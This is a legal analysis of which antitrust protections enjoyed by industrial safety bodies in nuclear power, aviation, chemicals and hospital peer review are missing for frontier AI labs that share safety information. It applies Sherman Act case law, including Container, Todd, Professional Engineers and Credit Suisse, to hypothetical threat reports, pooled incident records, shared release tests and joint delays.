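# Which antitrust protections of industrial safety bodies do frontier AI labs lack?

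## Why can sharing safety information with a rival break antitrust law?

Antitrust law, usually called competition law outside the United States, limits the agreements that competing firms can make. The main American statute covers every kind of agreement between competitors, not just price-fixing, and has no general exception for safety. If competing firms warn each other about a hazard, or agree on how much testing a product needs, a court can therefore examine how that affected competition.

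Nuclear operators, airlines, chemical companies and hospitals routinely share safety information with their competitors and seldom face antitrust suits over it. The usual explanation is that a sector regulator takes part, the firms have regulated prices or do not compete much over safety, and a statute keeps the shared information confidential. A sector regulator is a public agency with legal power over one industry's conduct, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

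Frontier AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, have begun to ask for similar freedom. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on labs in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and limits to development. He conceded that some of this would need "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions", according to the law firm Holland & Knight.

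### Section 1 and its two standards

The most important provision is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Courts read this as banning only agreements that restrain trade unreasonably, because every contract restrains somebody and a literal reading would outlaw ordinary business.

To prove a Section 1 violation, a plaintiff must first show that there was an agreement. If a lab reads about a rival's accident and holds back its own model, it hasn't agreed to anything, so Section 1 does not apply. When there is an agreement, courts usually apply one of two standards, as Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*.

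Under the per se rule, a court treats certain types of agreement as illegal without considering their effects or the reasons for them. Price-fixing, dividing up markets and restricting output usually fall under this rule. Most other agreements come under the rule of reason, where the court weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. The Supreme Court has settled on a three-step version, according to the law firm Crowell's *NCAA v. Alston Signals Peril for the NCAA's Amateurism Defense*. The plaintiff shows a substantial harm to competition, the defendant then shows a benefit to competition, and the plaintiff may respond by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit.

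### How courts judge an exchange of information

Exchanging information with a rival can lead to liability under Section 1 in two ways. A plaintiff can use the exchange as evidence of a hidden agreement to fix prices, or can challenge the exchange itself under the rule of reason, without claiming that the firms agreed on any price. The exchange is not illegal per se, even when the information is about prices.

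In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), the Supreme Court held that even an informal exchange of prices between rivals can be unlawful. Eighteen makers of cardboard boxes accounted for about 90% of shipments from plants in the southeastern United States. When one of them asked what a rival had last charged or quoted a particular customer, the rival usually answered and expected the same in return. None of them promised to charge a set price. The exchanges were irregular, prices were drifting down, and the number of manufacturers in the region rose from 30 to 51 in eight years. The Court still found a violation, because a firm that knew a competitor's price usually matched it. Three justices dissented because they thought the government had to prove an effect on prices in a market so easy to enter, and had failed to do so. Justice Fortas, who sided with the majority,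 found such proof in the record, including sharp price cuts in some periods when firms had stopped exchanging prices.

The fullest list of what courts look at comes from Judge Sotomayor (2001), in *Todd v. Exxon Corp*, a decision of the federal appeals court in New York. An Exxon employee had sued 14 oil and petrochemical companies, which together employed 80–90% of the industry's workforce, over detailed surveys of what they paid their professional staff. The court ruled only that her allegations, if true, described a violation. Its analysis covers these points:

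- How concentrated the market is. Fourteen companies were few enough in *Todd*, as eighteen had been in *Container*.
- Whether rivals' products are easy to compare. Jobs differ from company to company, but one of the surveys used certain jobs at Chevron as benchmarks, and Exxon could allegedly match 70–80% of its own jobs to them, which made pay for those jobs comparable.
- What period the data cover. Past prices are the least worrying, current prices are much more so, and courts treat exchanges of future prices as especially harmful.
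- Whether the data identify particular firms. An outside consultant compiled the oil companies' figures, yet some of the reports covered as few as three companies.
- Who sees the data. Publication helps the defendants, since customers or workers can bargain with what they learn. The oil companies told their employees nothing.
- Whether the firms also meet to discuss the figures. These companies allegedly met at least three times a year and talked about future salary budgets.

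Safety information looks suspect on this list's factors of age, detail and publicity, but less so on subject. A report of a new flaw in an AI model is useful while it is fresh, it has to identify which model failed and how, and the labs cannot safely publish it before a fix exists. But the exchanges in *Container* and *Todd* concerned prices and pay, where a firm that knows its rival's figure can match it. Knowing how a rival's model failed gives a lab no comparable means of raising its prices, unless the report also includes launch dates, costs or customers' names.

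### Why safety is a weak defence

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected public safety as a defense for an agreement that reduces competition. The Society, which had 69,000 members, forbade competitive bidding in its ethics code. Clients had to choose an engineer on background and reputation before discussing the fee. The Society argued that bidding would push engineers towards cheap work and endanger the public.

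The trial court had made no finding on whether bidding was dangerous, and the Supreme Court held that it did not need to, because the rule of reason concerns only an agreement's effect on competition. The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition is good policy, on the assumption that it improves every part of a bargain, including safety. It added that cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all cause serious harm, so an exception for dangerous products would come close to repealing the statute.

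The decision bars the defence that competition itself is unreasonable or dangerous in the defendant's line of work, but it leaves much else unaffected.

- A firm may act cautiously by itself. An engineer could refuse to discuss a price until he understood the job.
- An association may adopt a narrower rule. The Society was free to propose one aimed at deceptively low bids and ask the trial court to adjust its order.
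- A seller may impose restraints that protect the public from harm, if they are reasonably ancillary to that purpose and have no anticompetitive effect.
- An industry may take its case to Congress, which had already exempted farm cooperatives, insurers and some newspaper agreements from the full reach of the Act.

Firms may also argue that sharing information made their market work better, for example by letting buyers compare products, since that counts as a benefit to competition. Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Rehnquist, would have ruled more narrowly than the majority. He thought the bidding ban was so broad that it was unlawful under any approach, and saw no need to decide whether courts could ever consider other kinds of benefit from a profession's rules.

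The main holding still stands. In *NCAA v. Alston* (Gorsuch, 2021), the body that runs American college sport asked for more lenient antitrust treatment because its members serve an educational purpose. The Court refused, and again said that such requests should go to Congress.

### Who can sue, and for how much

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can both bring civil antitrust cases, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal ones. State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents or enforce their states' antitrust laws. Private businesses and individuals can also sue, and they bring most antitrust suits, according to an FTC statement cited by Felstead.

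A private plaintiff who wins an antitrust suit recovers treble damages, which are three times the loss it proves, plus its legal costs. The employee in *Todd* alleged that the surveys lowered professional pay at Exxon by $20 million a year. If she had proved that loss for the whole class she sought to represent, the award would have been $60 million for each year, based on Exxon's payroll alone. To win, she would also have had to show harm to competition across the market.

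A lab gains little revenue from warning a rival, so when the legality of doing so is in doubt, even a small chance of treble damages or years of litigation can outweigh the benefit to the lab. Felstead (2026) argues in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that this uncertainty may deter cooperation that would survive a court challenge.

### Kinds of protection, strongest first

Protection from such suits comes in several strengths.

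| Protection | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Express exemption | A statute's own words place stated conduct outside antitrust law | The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 cyber-sharing law), for exchanges of cyber threat information |
| Implied immunity | A court finds that a regulatory statute displaces antitrust law although it does not say so | Some conduct under the securities laws |
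| Reduced damages | The suit goes ahead, but the winner recovers its actual loss instead of three times that sum | The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, for joint research |
| Agency guidance | Enforcers indicate what they are unlikely to challenge; private plaintiffs can still sue | A Justice Department business review letter |
| Facts that make a suit unlikely | The law applies in full, but nobody has a loss worth suing over | Regulated prices that the cooperation cannot raise |

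Besides capping damages, the research statute in the third row guarantees that qualifying joint ventures are judged under the rule of reason and allows the recovery of legal fees, as Felstead explains. It expressly excludes agreements that restrict output.

Any row of the table might explain why nobody sues an industry, and the three conditions may correspond to different rows. An industry could meet all three and still have no immunity. A regulator with enough power over the conduct in question could support implied immunity, while one that merely attends the meetings might only make a suit look unpromising. Regulated prices and weak rivalry belong in the bottom row because they leave a plaintiff with little harm to prove but don't change any legal rule. Confidentiality is harder to place. A statute that keeps safety records secret can persuade firms to hand them over, and may keep them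 from a plaintiff's lawyers, but it doesn't make any agreement between the firms lawful.

### Four test cases, with no protection at all

Four kinds of AI safety cooperation, ordered from least to most antitrust risk, show how the law would apply to labs with none of these protections.

The mildest case is a threat report. Suppose a lab discovers a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, that yields usable instructions for making a nerve agent. The lab suspects that the same prompt works on other models, so it sends it to two rivals. A single unprompted warning may not amount to an agreement, but a standing arrangement to trade warnings probably does, since the expectation that rivals would reciprocate was enough in *Container*. If there is an agreement, a court would apply the rule of reason, and the plaintiff would struggle because each lab still decides for itself what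 to fix, when to release and what to charge. The risk grows if the labs also agree on their response, for example by all withdrawing the same feature.

Suppose next that six labs pool their incident records in a shared database, listing the date, model, cause and repair for every accident and near miss. The rule of reason applies again, but the *Todd* factors now carry more weight. With only six labs, each can subtract its own entries from the total and study the other five, and a breakdown by type of model might narrow those to one lab. Entries about unreleased models would reveal upcoming products to competitors. The labs could lower the risk by delaying the data and removing names, or by using a trusted intermediary, a body that collects rivals' data and returns only what cannot be traced to one firm. Hiring an outsider is not enough by itself, as the oil companies' consultant shows.

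A common release test goes further, because it governs what the labs sell. The labs might agree, for example, that none of them will release a model until it passes the same test of whether it helps a novice build a biological weapon. A plaintiff would argue that this is an agreement to withhold products, which restricts output and is therefore illegal per se. The labs would call it a product standard that lets customers compare models. Felstead considers a harsher scheme, proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in 2023, in which one lab's failed evaluation obliges the others to pause as well. He thinks an independent auditor and objective tests could make it arguable that even that scheme belongs under the rule of reason. The argument should be stronger for a test that stops only the model that fails it. Under the rule of reason, the court would consider who designed the test, whether smaller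 labs can afford it, and whether it is stricter than the hazard requires. *Professional Engineers* rules out the labs' most natural argument, that competition would push them into unsafe releases without the test.

The riskiest case is a joint delay, in which, for example, three labs with new models almost ready agree to hold them back for three months while they study a danger that one of them has found. This is an agreement among competitors to supply less for a time, and Holland & Knight doubts that any safety justification would save an agreement that a court classed as a naked output restriction. The labs could argue against the per se rule, because courts sometimes decline to apply it to arrangements they have little experience of, as Felstead notes from an earlier case on college sport. Holland & Knight regards the choice between the per se rule and the rule of reason as decisive.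 It may matter less here, because even under the rule of reason the labs would have to name a benefit to competition, and their reason for delaying is that competing had become dangerous. The same delay would be lawful if each lab had chosen it independently, or if a statute or regulation had required it.

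## What protects the safety bodies of nuclear power, aviation, chemicals and hospitals?

Of the four industries, only hospitals have a statute that limits antitrust liability for their safety work, and it covers only doctors' reviews of other doctors' competence. Plaintiffs seldom sue the main safety bodies in nuclear power, aviation and chemicals because those bodies' members exchange information about hazards, which is hard to turn into a claim about higher prices or lower pay. The same industries do face antitrust suits over fares, prices and wages.

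### Nuclear power

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a Pennsylvania plant where a reactor core partly melted. They believed that one accident could ruin every nuclear company. INPO is a private body that inspects its members' plants and shares lessons among them. Membership is voluntary, but according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs.

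The industry's regulator is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which came out in May 2026, INPO describes how operators learn about each other's plants:

- Event reports. In the early 1980s INPO set up a network to screen reports of unusual events at American and foreign plants. US plants alone produced several thousand a year, too many for one utility to sift affordably, as an NRC document from that period explains. INPO now publishes its own reports on worrying trends, and the recommendations in the most serious ones become standards for the industry.
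- Performance data. INPO staff follow data from every station between inspections. One person covers about six stations, and the leaders of each American station receive a written assessment twice a quarter.
- Inspections. A team visits each plant about every two years, and INPO borrows experts from other utilities for its reviews. On some of these visits the team scores the plant from 1 to 5 and tells the utility's chief executive the result.
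- Training. An independent board accredits each plant's training programmes. It can put a weak programme on probation or withdraw its accreditation.
- Meetings. More than 4,000 people attend over 100 seminars, workshops and working meetings at INPO in an average year.

Several of these features would count against INPO under the *Todd* factors, because the data are current, members meet often, and outsiders see little. A campaign group, Retire Nine Mile One, complained to a US senator that INPO did not have to share its findings with the NRC and that the public could not read its reports. The type of information members exchange works in INPO's favour, since a report about a failed pump reveals no prices.

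INPO's event reports resemble the first two test cases, the threat report and the pooled incident record. Its standards and accreditation are closer to a common release test, although the NRC, not INPO, can revoke a plant's licence.

The NRC works with INPO but does not run it. The NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007) with INPO records both bodies' wish to keep exchanging experience, information and data on plant safety and security. A newer agreement dates from December 2022, and the NRC scheduled the latest annual meeting under it, open to the public, for 26 August 2026. NRC staff may observe the accreditation board and, on request, join the teams that check training programmes.

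Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that the NRC had in a sense delegated some of its authority over training to INPO, but the national report describes the NRC as independent of INPO and of the accreditation process. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, called INPO's inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". The NRC does take part, but much of what INPO asks of its members goes beyond what the NRC requires.

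The regulator does not make anyone join either. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new types of reactor had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. INPO said it had signed confidentiality agreements with seven other companies in the wider market and begun talks with five more.

The statute that governs nuclear plants gives INPO no exemption. Under the U.S. Code's *Antitrust provisions governing licenses* (2010), nothing in the chapter on atomic energy relieves anyone from the Sherman Act or the other main antitrust laws. Such a provision, which keeps antitrust law in force alongside a regulatory statute, is called a savings clause. Nuclear operators also risk more from an antitrust judgment than most firms do, because the NRC may suspend or revoke an operator's licence if a court finds that it broke antitrust law in its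 licensed activity. The NRC must also report apparent violations to the Attorney General. In 2005 Congress ended a separate antitrust review for new applications to build or run a plant, but the savings clause remains in the U.S. Code.

Nuclear operators have some agency guidance. The Department of Justice cleared eight utilities to form a joint venture to pool purchasing and other resources (*Justice Department Approves Cooperative Activities of Nuclear Power Electric Utilities*, 1996). In 2012 it said it would not challenge the STARS Alliance, through which seven operators of similar reactors planned to share good practice, staff and spare parts. They also planned to coordinate their responses to the rules the NRC adopted after the Fukushima disaster.

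The Department relied mainly on facts about the market:

- Most of the members sold electricity in separate areas and did not compete with each other.
- In the two cases where members had reactors in the same transmission area, those reactors were unlikely to affect the price.
- The members could not share sensitive information about prices or marketing.
- The venture covered 13 of the country's 104 commercial reactors.

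These reasons don't depend on the NRC taking part, but they apply only partly to INPO, because it includes every operator and so any that compete with each other. The Department also counted increased safety among the results that could make the venture good for competition. That is more generous than the Supreme Court's approach in *Professional Engineers*, but unlike the engineers' bidding ban, STARS did not restrict anything its members sold. The Department reserved the right to sue if the venture harmed competition.

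In a federal court in Maryland, nuclear operators, engineers and technicians are suing the companies that run all 54 US nuclear plants. They allege that since 2003 the companies have exchanged pay data through two consultants and an association of personnel managers, and used it to hold down wages. *Nuclear Power Antitrust Litigation*, an account by the workers' lawyers at Cohen Milstein, lists the industry's "history and culture of collaboration" among the features that made the alleged conspiracy easier.

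The companies asked the court to dismiss the case in March 2026. In May, NextEra Energy agreed to pay $9.5 million to settle the claims against it, according to Law360's *Dorrell et al v. Constellation Energy Corporation et al*. The settlement is not a finding that NextEra broke the law. But the NRC's oversight did not prevent a Section 1 suit over the industry's alleged exchange of pay information, and the workers' lawyers are using the industry's habit of cooperation as evidence.

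### Aviation

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), founded in 1997, brings together aircraft makers, airlines, unions and government agencies to decide which safety measures to pursue. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, leads it jointly with the industry. The Flight Safety Foundation's *New CAST Charter* (2011) lists a Delta Air Lines vice president as one of the industry co-chairs.

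The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) listed Airbus, Boeing and airline trade associations among its members in 2017. General Electric represented two rival engine makers, Pratt & Whitney and Rolls-Royce, as well as itself. Members analyse accident data, choose measures by consensus and commit to them voluntarily. Their first goal was to cut the rate of fatal accidents in US commercial aviation by 80% by 2007, and their second was to halve the remaining risk of death between 2010 and 2025. In a statement carried in AviationPros' *FAA and Industry Move Forward on US Air Carrier Training*, the FAA credits CAST with part of the fall in that risk, alongside new aircraft and regulations, but does not separate CAST's share.

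Much of the data comes from the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS), which the FAA started in 2007. Airlines contribute flight data recordings and voluntary reports from pilots and other staff. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, holds the data and removes details that would identify an airline or crew. An airline can compare its own rate of unstable landing approaches, for example, with the industry's, but it can't look up a named competitor's. MITRE acts as a trusted intermediary and, unlike the consultant in *Todd*, works under a programme that a regulator helps to govern.

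Statutes restrict the disclosure of safety information that airlines voluntarily give the FAA, but they do not exempt CAST or ASIAS from antitrust law. Congress lets the Department of Transportation grant antitrust immunity to certain agreements on international flights, which is how some airline alliances can set fares together. Congress has passed no comparable exemption for sharing safety data.

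In 1992 the Justice Department sued eight airlines and the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, the clearinghouse they used to distribute their fares. It alleged that the airlines negotiated fare increases without meeting, by announcing changes in advance and then adjusting or withdrawing them in response to each other. The defendants settled, the last of them in 1994, and accepted limits on how they could announce fares. ASIAS carries records of past flights that no participant can trace to a rival, whereas the fare system carried each airline's future prices.

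CAST's joint commitments carry more antitrust risk than the data pool. If airlines agree to install the same equipment, they are agreeing on a cost and on one aspect of the product, and a passenger could argue that they passed the cost on in fares. That claim would be hard to win because each airline decides for itself whether to carry out a measure, and the agreement leaves it free to set its own fares. The FAA's presence also helps, since officials would hear any discussion of prices, but it does not turn a voluntary commitment into a legal requirement.

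### Chemicals

The chemical industry's two main safety bodies appear to have neither a regulator nor a confidentiality statute, so the industry is the best test of whether safety bodies need them.

The American Institute of Chemical Engineers founded the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) in 1985, a few months after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Engineers from competing companies write technical guidelines together through the CCPS, and members can share accounts of accidents in a database that leaves out company names. Responsible Care, a broader programme on safety, health and pollution, began in Canada. The main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted it in 1988 and requires its members to take part.

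The Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration both set rules for preventing accidents at chemical plants, but neither agency leads these two bodies or supervises the exchanges between their members. No statute makes those exchanges confidential or exempts them from antitrust law. The government doesn't regulate chemical prices either. Of the conditions, the industry arguably meets only half of the second, weak rivalry over safety, because buyers of chlorine rarely choose a supplier by its accident record.

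A lack of interest from antitrust plaintiffs does not explain this record. In 2013 a jury found that Dow Chemical had conspired to fix the prices of chemicals used in polyurethane, and the judgment exceeded $1 billion after the court trebled the damages. The case had nothing to do with Responsible Care or the CCPS.

Chemical companies have therefore cooperated on safety for about four decades without a regulator taking part or a special secrecy law. Neither can be strictly necessary for such cooperation. But a programme may also avoid suits because it requires little of its members, so it matters whether Responsible Care changed what the companies did.

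Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested this in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They compared plants owned by members and non-members between 1987 and 1996, using the federal inventory in which manufacturers report their toxic releases, and weighted the releases by toxicity. Large plants and some kinds of production naturally pollute more, so King and Lenox estimated what a plant of a given size and industry would normally emit and measured whether each plant moved above or below that benchmark over time.

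Members improved no faster than non-members, and the results suggested they improved more slowly. King and Lenox attributed this to the lack of explicit penalties, which let companies benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work. Because companies chose whether to join the association, the comparison cannot prove that membership itself slowed their improvement.

The study measured pollution, but the results for accidents look different. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran estimated that Responsible Care reduced the likelihood of accidents at members' plants by about two-thirds between 1988 and 2001. They tried to correct for companies choosing to join by using differences in the regulatory pressure firms faced over pollution. If that correction works, the programme improved safety even though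 it did little to reduce emissions.

The lack of penalties helps under antitrust law. A company that ignored a Responsible Care code lost little, so it would have had trouble showing that the programme restrained it. INPO can place a training programme on probation, and insurers consult its standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what premium, according to Camacho. Such powers probably make a safety body more effective, but they also give an excluded or downgraded firm a reason to sue. The association later required Responsible Care members to obtain outside certification, which made the programme somewhat more like INPO.

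### Hospitals

Hospital peer review has those powers, and it has led to antitrust suits. A committee of a hospital's doctors examines a colleague's work and can recommend that the hospital bar the colleague from treating patients there. The reviewers know the medicine, but some may compete with the doctor they are judging.

This happened in *Patrick v. Burget*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1988. Timothy Patrick was a surgeon in Astoria, Oregon, a town with one hospital. Most of the hospital's medical staff belonged to a private practice, the Astoria Clinic. Patrick worked there until 1973, when he turned down a partnership and started a competing practice. The clinic's doctors then largely stopped referring patients to him, and in 1981 one of them asked the hospital to review his right to practise there. Another chaired the committee that heard the case. Patrick resigned before the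 committee decided and sued under the Sherman Act.

A jury awarded him $650,000 on his antitrust claims, which the trial court trebled to $1.95 million. The appeals court overturned the award, although it saw substantial evidence that the doctors had acted in bad faith. It reasoned that Oregon required hospitals to carry out peer review, and that conduct under such a state programme was immune.

The Supreme Court unanimously restored Patrick's victory. Private parties can claim a state's immunity only if state officials have, and actually use, the power to review particular anticompetitive acts and reject those that conflict with state policy. The defendants pointed to Oregon's health division, medical board and courts, but none of these bodies reviewed whether a decision to remove a doctor was right on the merits. The defendants also warned that the threat of treble damages would discourage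 doctors from serving on review committees. The Court answered, as it had in *Professional Engineers*, that such arguments should be made to Congress.

Congress had already acted. The Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986, which it passed while the case was under way, includes a finding that treble damages unreasonably discouraged peer review. It was too late to cover the events in Astoria. Under the Act, participants in a review do not owe damages if the decision against the doctor meets four standards:

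- The reviewers reasonably believed that they were furthering the quality of health care.
- They made a reasonable effort to obtain the facts.
- The doctor received adequate notice and a hearing, or other procedures that were fair in the circumstances.
- The reviewers reasonably believed that the facts justified the decision.

Courts presume that a review met these standards unless the doctor proves otherwise. A hospital is certain to meet the third standard if it follows a procedure in the Act that bars the doctor's direct economic competitors from the hearing panel. The Astoria committee would have had difficulty meeting that requirement.

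The Act leaves several routes open:

- Injunctions. The Act bars awards of damages, so a doctor can still ask a court to order the hospital to restore his right to practise there.
- Government suits. The Justice Department, the FTC and state attorneys general can still bring antitrust cases.
- Civil rights claims. A doctor who alleges unlawful discrimination can still seek damages.
- Competitive motives. A decision based mainly on a doctor's fees, advertising or other efforts to win business does not count as a protected review.
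- The cost of the case. The hospital may need to produce evidence and argue for years before a court confirms that it owes no damages. It can recover its legal fees only if the doctor's claim was frivolous or in bad faith.

On the previous section's scale, the Act gives more protection than reduced damages because it can remove private damages altogether, but less than an express exemption because it does not make the conduct lawful.

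It also covers only decisions about individual doctors and other members of the medical staff, so rival hospitals need another source of protection to compare drug errors or equipment failures. They share this information largely through patient safety organisations. A 2005 statute keeps that material confidential but does not exempt the hospitals from antitrust law. To help competing hospitals learn about dangerous doctors, the 1986 Act created a national data bank. Hospitals must report serious disciplinary decisions to it and consult it before they admit a doctor to their staff.

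### How frontier AI compares

Frontier AI labs share information about threats and vulnerabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. Their closest equivalent to a participating regulator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests models by agreement with the labs and has no licensing power.

The four industries do not support the claim that all three conditions must be present. Chemicals lack at least two of them, yet nobody seems to have brought a major antitrust case against Responsible Care or the CCPS over shared safety information. Weak rivalry over safety comes closest to being common to all four industries. Hospital peer review, where rivalry between doctors can be strong, is the activity that Congress had to protect by statute.

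The absence of lawsuits does not prove that the conduct is lawful, because injured firms may not know what their rivals exchange, or may have lost too little to justify the cost of suing. Lawyers in a new industry also have no such record to rely on. Still, the comparison suggests that the labs' legal position depends on the kind of cooperation. A threat report resembles exchanges that have gone on for decades without an exemption, while a common release test that could keep a competitor off the market is more like the review that cost the Astoria doctors $1.95 million.

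| Industry and body | Does a sector regulator take part? | Regulated prices or weak rivalry over safety? | Statutory confidentiality? | Express antitrust exemption? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear: INPO | Yes. The NRC cooperates and observes, but does not run INPO | Largely, though some operators sell power in competitive markets | Partial | No. A savings clause keeps antitrust law in force |
| Aviation: CAST and ASIAS | Yes. The FAA co-leads CAST and helps govern ASIAS | Weak rivalry over safety; unregulated fares | Yes, for safety data that airlines volunteer | No |
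| Chemicals: CCPS and Responsible Care | No. Agencies regulate plants but do not lead either body | Weak rivalry over plant safety; unregulated prices | No | No |
| Hospitals: peer review | Generally no. Doctors run the committees | Mixed. Medicare sets many prices, but doctors compete for patients | Yes, mainly under state law | Partial. No private antitrust damages for reviews that meet the 1986 Act's standards |
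| Frontier AI: Frontier Model Forum | No. CAISI tests models by agreement and cannot license them | No price regulation; rivalry over safety is disputed | Only for some cyber threat information | Only for some cyber threat information, under the 2015 cyber-sharing law |

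## When does government regulation displace antitrust law?

Regulation displaces antitrust law only when an agency has power over the conduct, uses that power, and could not do its job properly if antitrust courts also judged that conduct. The regulation of most firms doesn't meet that test, so they have to obey both their regulator and antitrust law. In nuclear power and aviation, the regulator's participation probably helps the safety bodies defend their conduct, but it does not make them immune from antitrust law.

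### The presumption against immunity

Congress can specify in a statute whether antitrust law applies. The Webb-Pomerene Act expressly exempts some joint exporting, while the Telecommunications Act of 1996 keeps antitrust law in force. Many regulatory statutes do neither, so a defendant seeking immunity must argue that the statute implies it (implied immunity).

Courts presume that a statute of this kind leaves antitrust law in force. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court described repeals of antitrust law by implication as "strongly disfavored". The Court let the government challenge a bank merger that the federal banking regulator had approved.

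To overcome the presumption, a defendant must show a "plain repugnancy" between the two laws, meaning that the regulatory scheme could not work as Congress intended if antitrust law also applied. Showing that both laws cover the same firm isn't enough, because a firm can usually comply with both.

### How the securities cases shaped the test

Most of the law on implied immunity comes from disputes about the securities industry, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates.

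The starting point is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963). Harold Silver had two Dallas firms that traded bonds and unlisted shares. Neither belonged to the Exchange, but both relied on private telephone lines to other traders, including Exchange members, for quick price quotations. In February 1959 the Exchange ordered its members to disconnect their lines to his firms. It gave Silver no warning and repeatedly refused to tell him why.

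In an unregulated industry, this would have been illegal per se as a group boycott, in which competitors jointly refuse to deal with another firm. The Exchange argued that the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required it to police its members, including their dealings with outsiders. The Court agreed that the rules on telephone lines served that duty but still denied the Exchange antitrust immunity. The SEC could order changes to the Exchange's rules but could not review how the Exchange applied them in a particular case, so without antitrust law nobody would have checked whether the Exchange was misusing its power. The Court held that the 1934 Act displaced antitrust law only where necessary to make the Act work, and only to the minimum extent necessary.

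The Exchange did get more limited protection. It could defend a particular decision under the rule of reason by showing that the decision served the aims of the 1934 Act. It lost because cutting off a firm without notice or a hearing served none of those aims.

*Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975) concerned a practice that the SEC did have the power to review. Members of the Exchange had agreed on the commissions they charged for sales of up to $500,000, which is price-fixing and normally illegal per se. But the 1934 Act gave the SEC authority over "reasonable rates of commission", and the SEC had studied those rates closely since 1959 and required major changes to them. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the commissions were immune from antitrust law because the Exchange might otherwise have faced contradictory demands. An antitrust court would consider only competition, whereas the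 SEC also had to consider the economic health of investors, exchanges and the industry.

Two features of *Gordon* make immunity easier to obtain than *Silver* might suggest:

- The SEC had never formally ordered the exchanges to fix commissions. The Court thought that its scrutiny and approval had the same effect as an order.
- The SEC had abolished fixed commissions shortly before the ruling. The immunity survived because Congress had left the SEC a power to bring them back in some circumstances.

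In *United States v. National Association of Securities Dealers* (*NASD*, 1975), the Justice Department sued a dealers' association, several mutual funds and the firms that sold the funds' shares. It objected to agreements that restricted how investors and dealers could resell those shares. Congress had allowed funds to impose such restrictions if they disclosed them and complied with any SEC rules. The SEC had accepted the restrictions for more than 30 years without introducing tighter rules.

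The U.S. Supreme Court found the agreements immune by five votes to four. It treated the SEC's long acceptance as an informed decision, because Congress had intended the funds to act first and the SEC to intervene if necessary. A regulator's inaction can therefore support immunity, provided a statute gives the regulator the power to stop the conduct.

### The four considerations in Credit Suisse

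The Court brought these cases together in *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007). When a company first sells shares to the public, a group of banks usually estimates demand, agrees a price with the company, buys the shares and resells them to investors. Sixty investors sued ten leading investment banks over several hundred such sales by technology companies between 1997 and 2000. They alleged that the banks had agreed to supply popular shares only to investors who accepted conditions such as buying more of the same shares later at rising prices, paying unusually high commissions on other purchases or buying less attractive shares.

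The U.S. Supreme Court looked at four considerations:

- Power to supervise the conduct. The SEC could forbid, permit or limit almost everything the banks did when they sold new shares, including what they said to potential buyers.
- Use of that power. The SEC had written detailed rules about those conversations and had brought cases against banks that broke them.
- Conduct at the centre of the regulated field. Joint selling of new shares helps companies to raise capital, and the SEC itself considered it essential.
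- Risk of conflicting demands. The parties could reasonably dispute only this point.

The Court found antitrust law and securities law incompatible, even though it assumed for the sake of argument that the SEC would keep prohibiting the conduct the investors complained about. The investors had a good argument that the two laws did not conflict, because the SEC already prohibited that conduct and both laws therefore seemed to require the same thing.

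Its reason was that lawful and unlawful conduct looked very similar. Before a sale was complete, a bank could not ask customers whether they planned to buy more shares as soon as trading began, but the SEC encouraged it to ask what they hoped to own in three to six months. A single conversation might cover both subjects, and juries around the country, with no expertise in securities, could reach different conclusions about the same evidence. Banks worried about treble damages might then avoid conversations that the SEC wanted them to have.

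The Court also saw little need for antitrust suits in this area. The SEC enforced its own rules, injured investors could recover damages under securities law, and Congress required the SEC to consider competition when it made rules.

In the trial court, the SEC had argued for complete immunity and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division had argued for none. The Solicitor General, who represents the government in the Supreme Court, proposed a compromise in which the trial court would try to separate forbidden from permitted conduct. The majority doubted that a court could do this reliably. It left open whether banks that divided up markets among themselves would be immune, since that conduct was less central to selling new shares.

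Justice Stevens agreed that the investors should lose, but he saw no need for immunity. In his view, banks that sell new shares together are a joint venture that benefits competition, and the investors had not suffered the kind of harm that antitrust law addresses. A safety body could similarly argue that its members' exchanges don't restrain competition. If they don't, it can win without showing that regulation displaces the Sherman Act.

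### Regulated firms that received no immunity

Heavy regulation of an industry does not shield every decision its firms make from antitrust law. Otter Tail, an electric utility, supplied 465 of the 510 towns in its area of Minnesota and the Dakotas. When some towns' contracts expired and they voted to set up their own systems, Otter Tail refused to sell them wholesale power or carry power to them from other suppliers. The government sued it for monopolisation under Section 2 of the Sherman Act.

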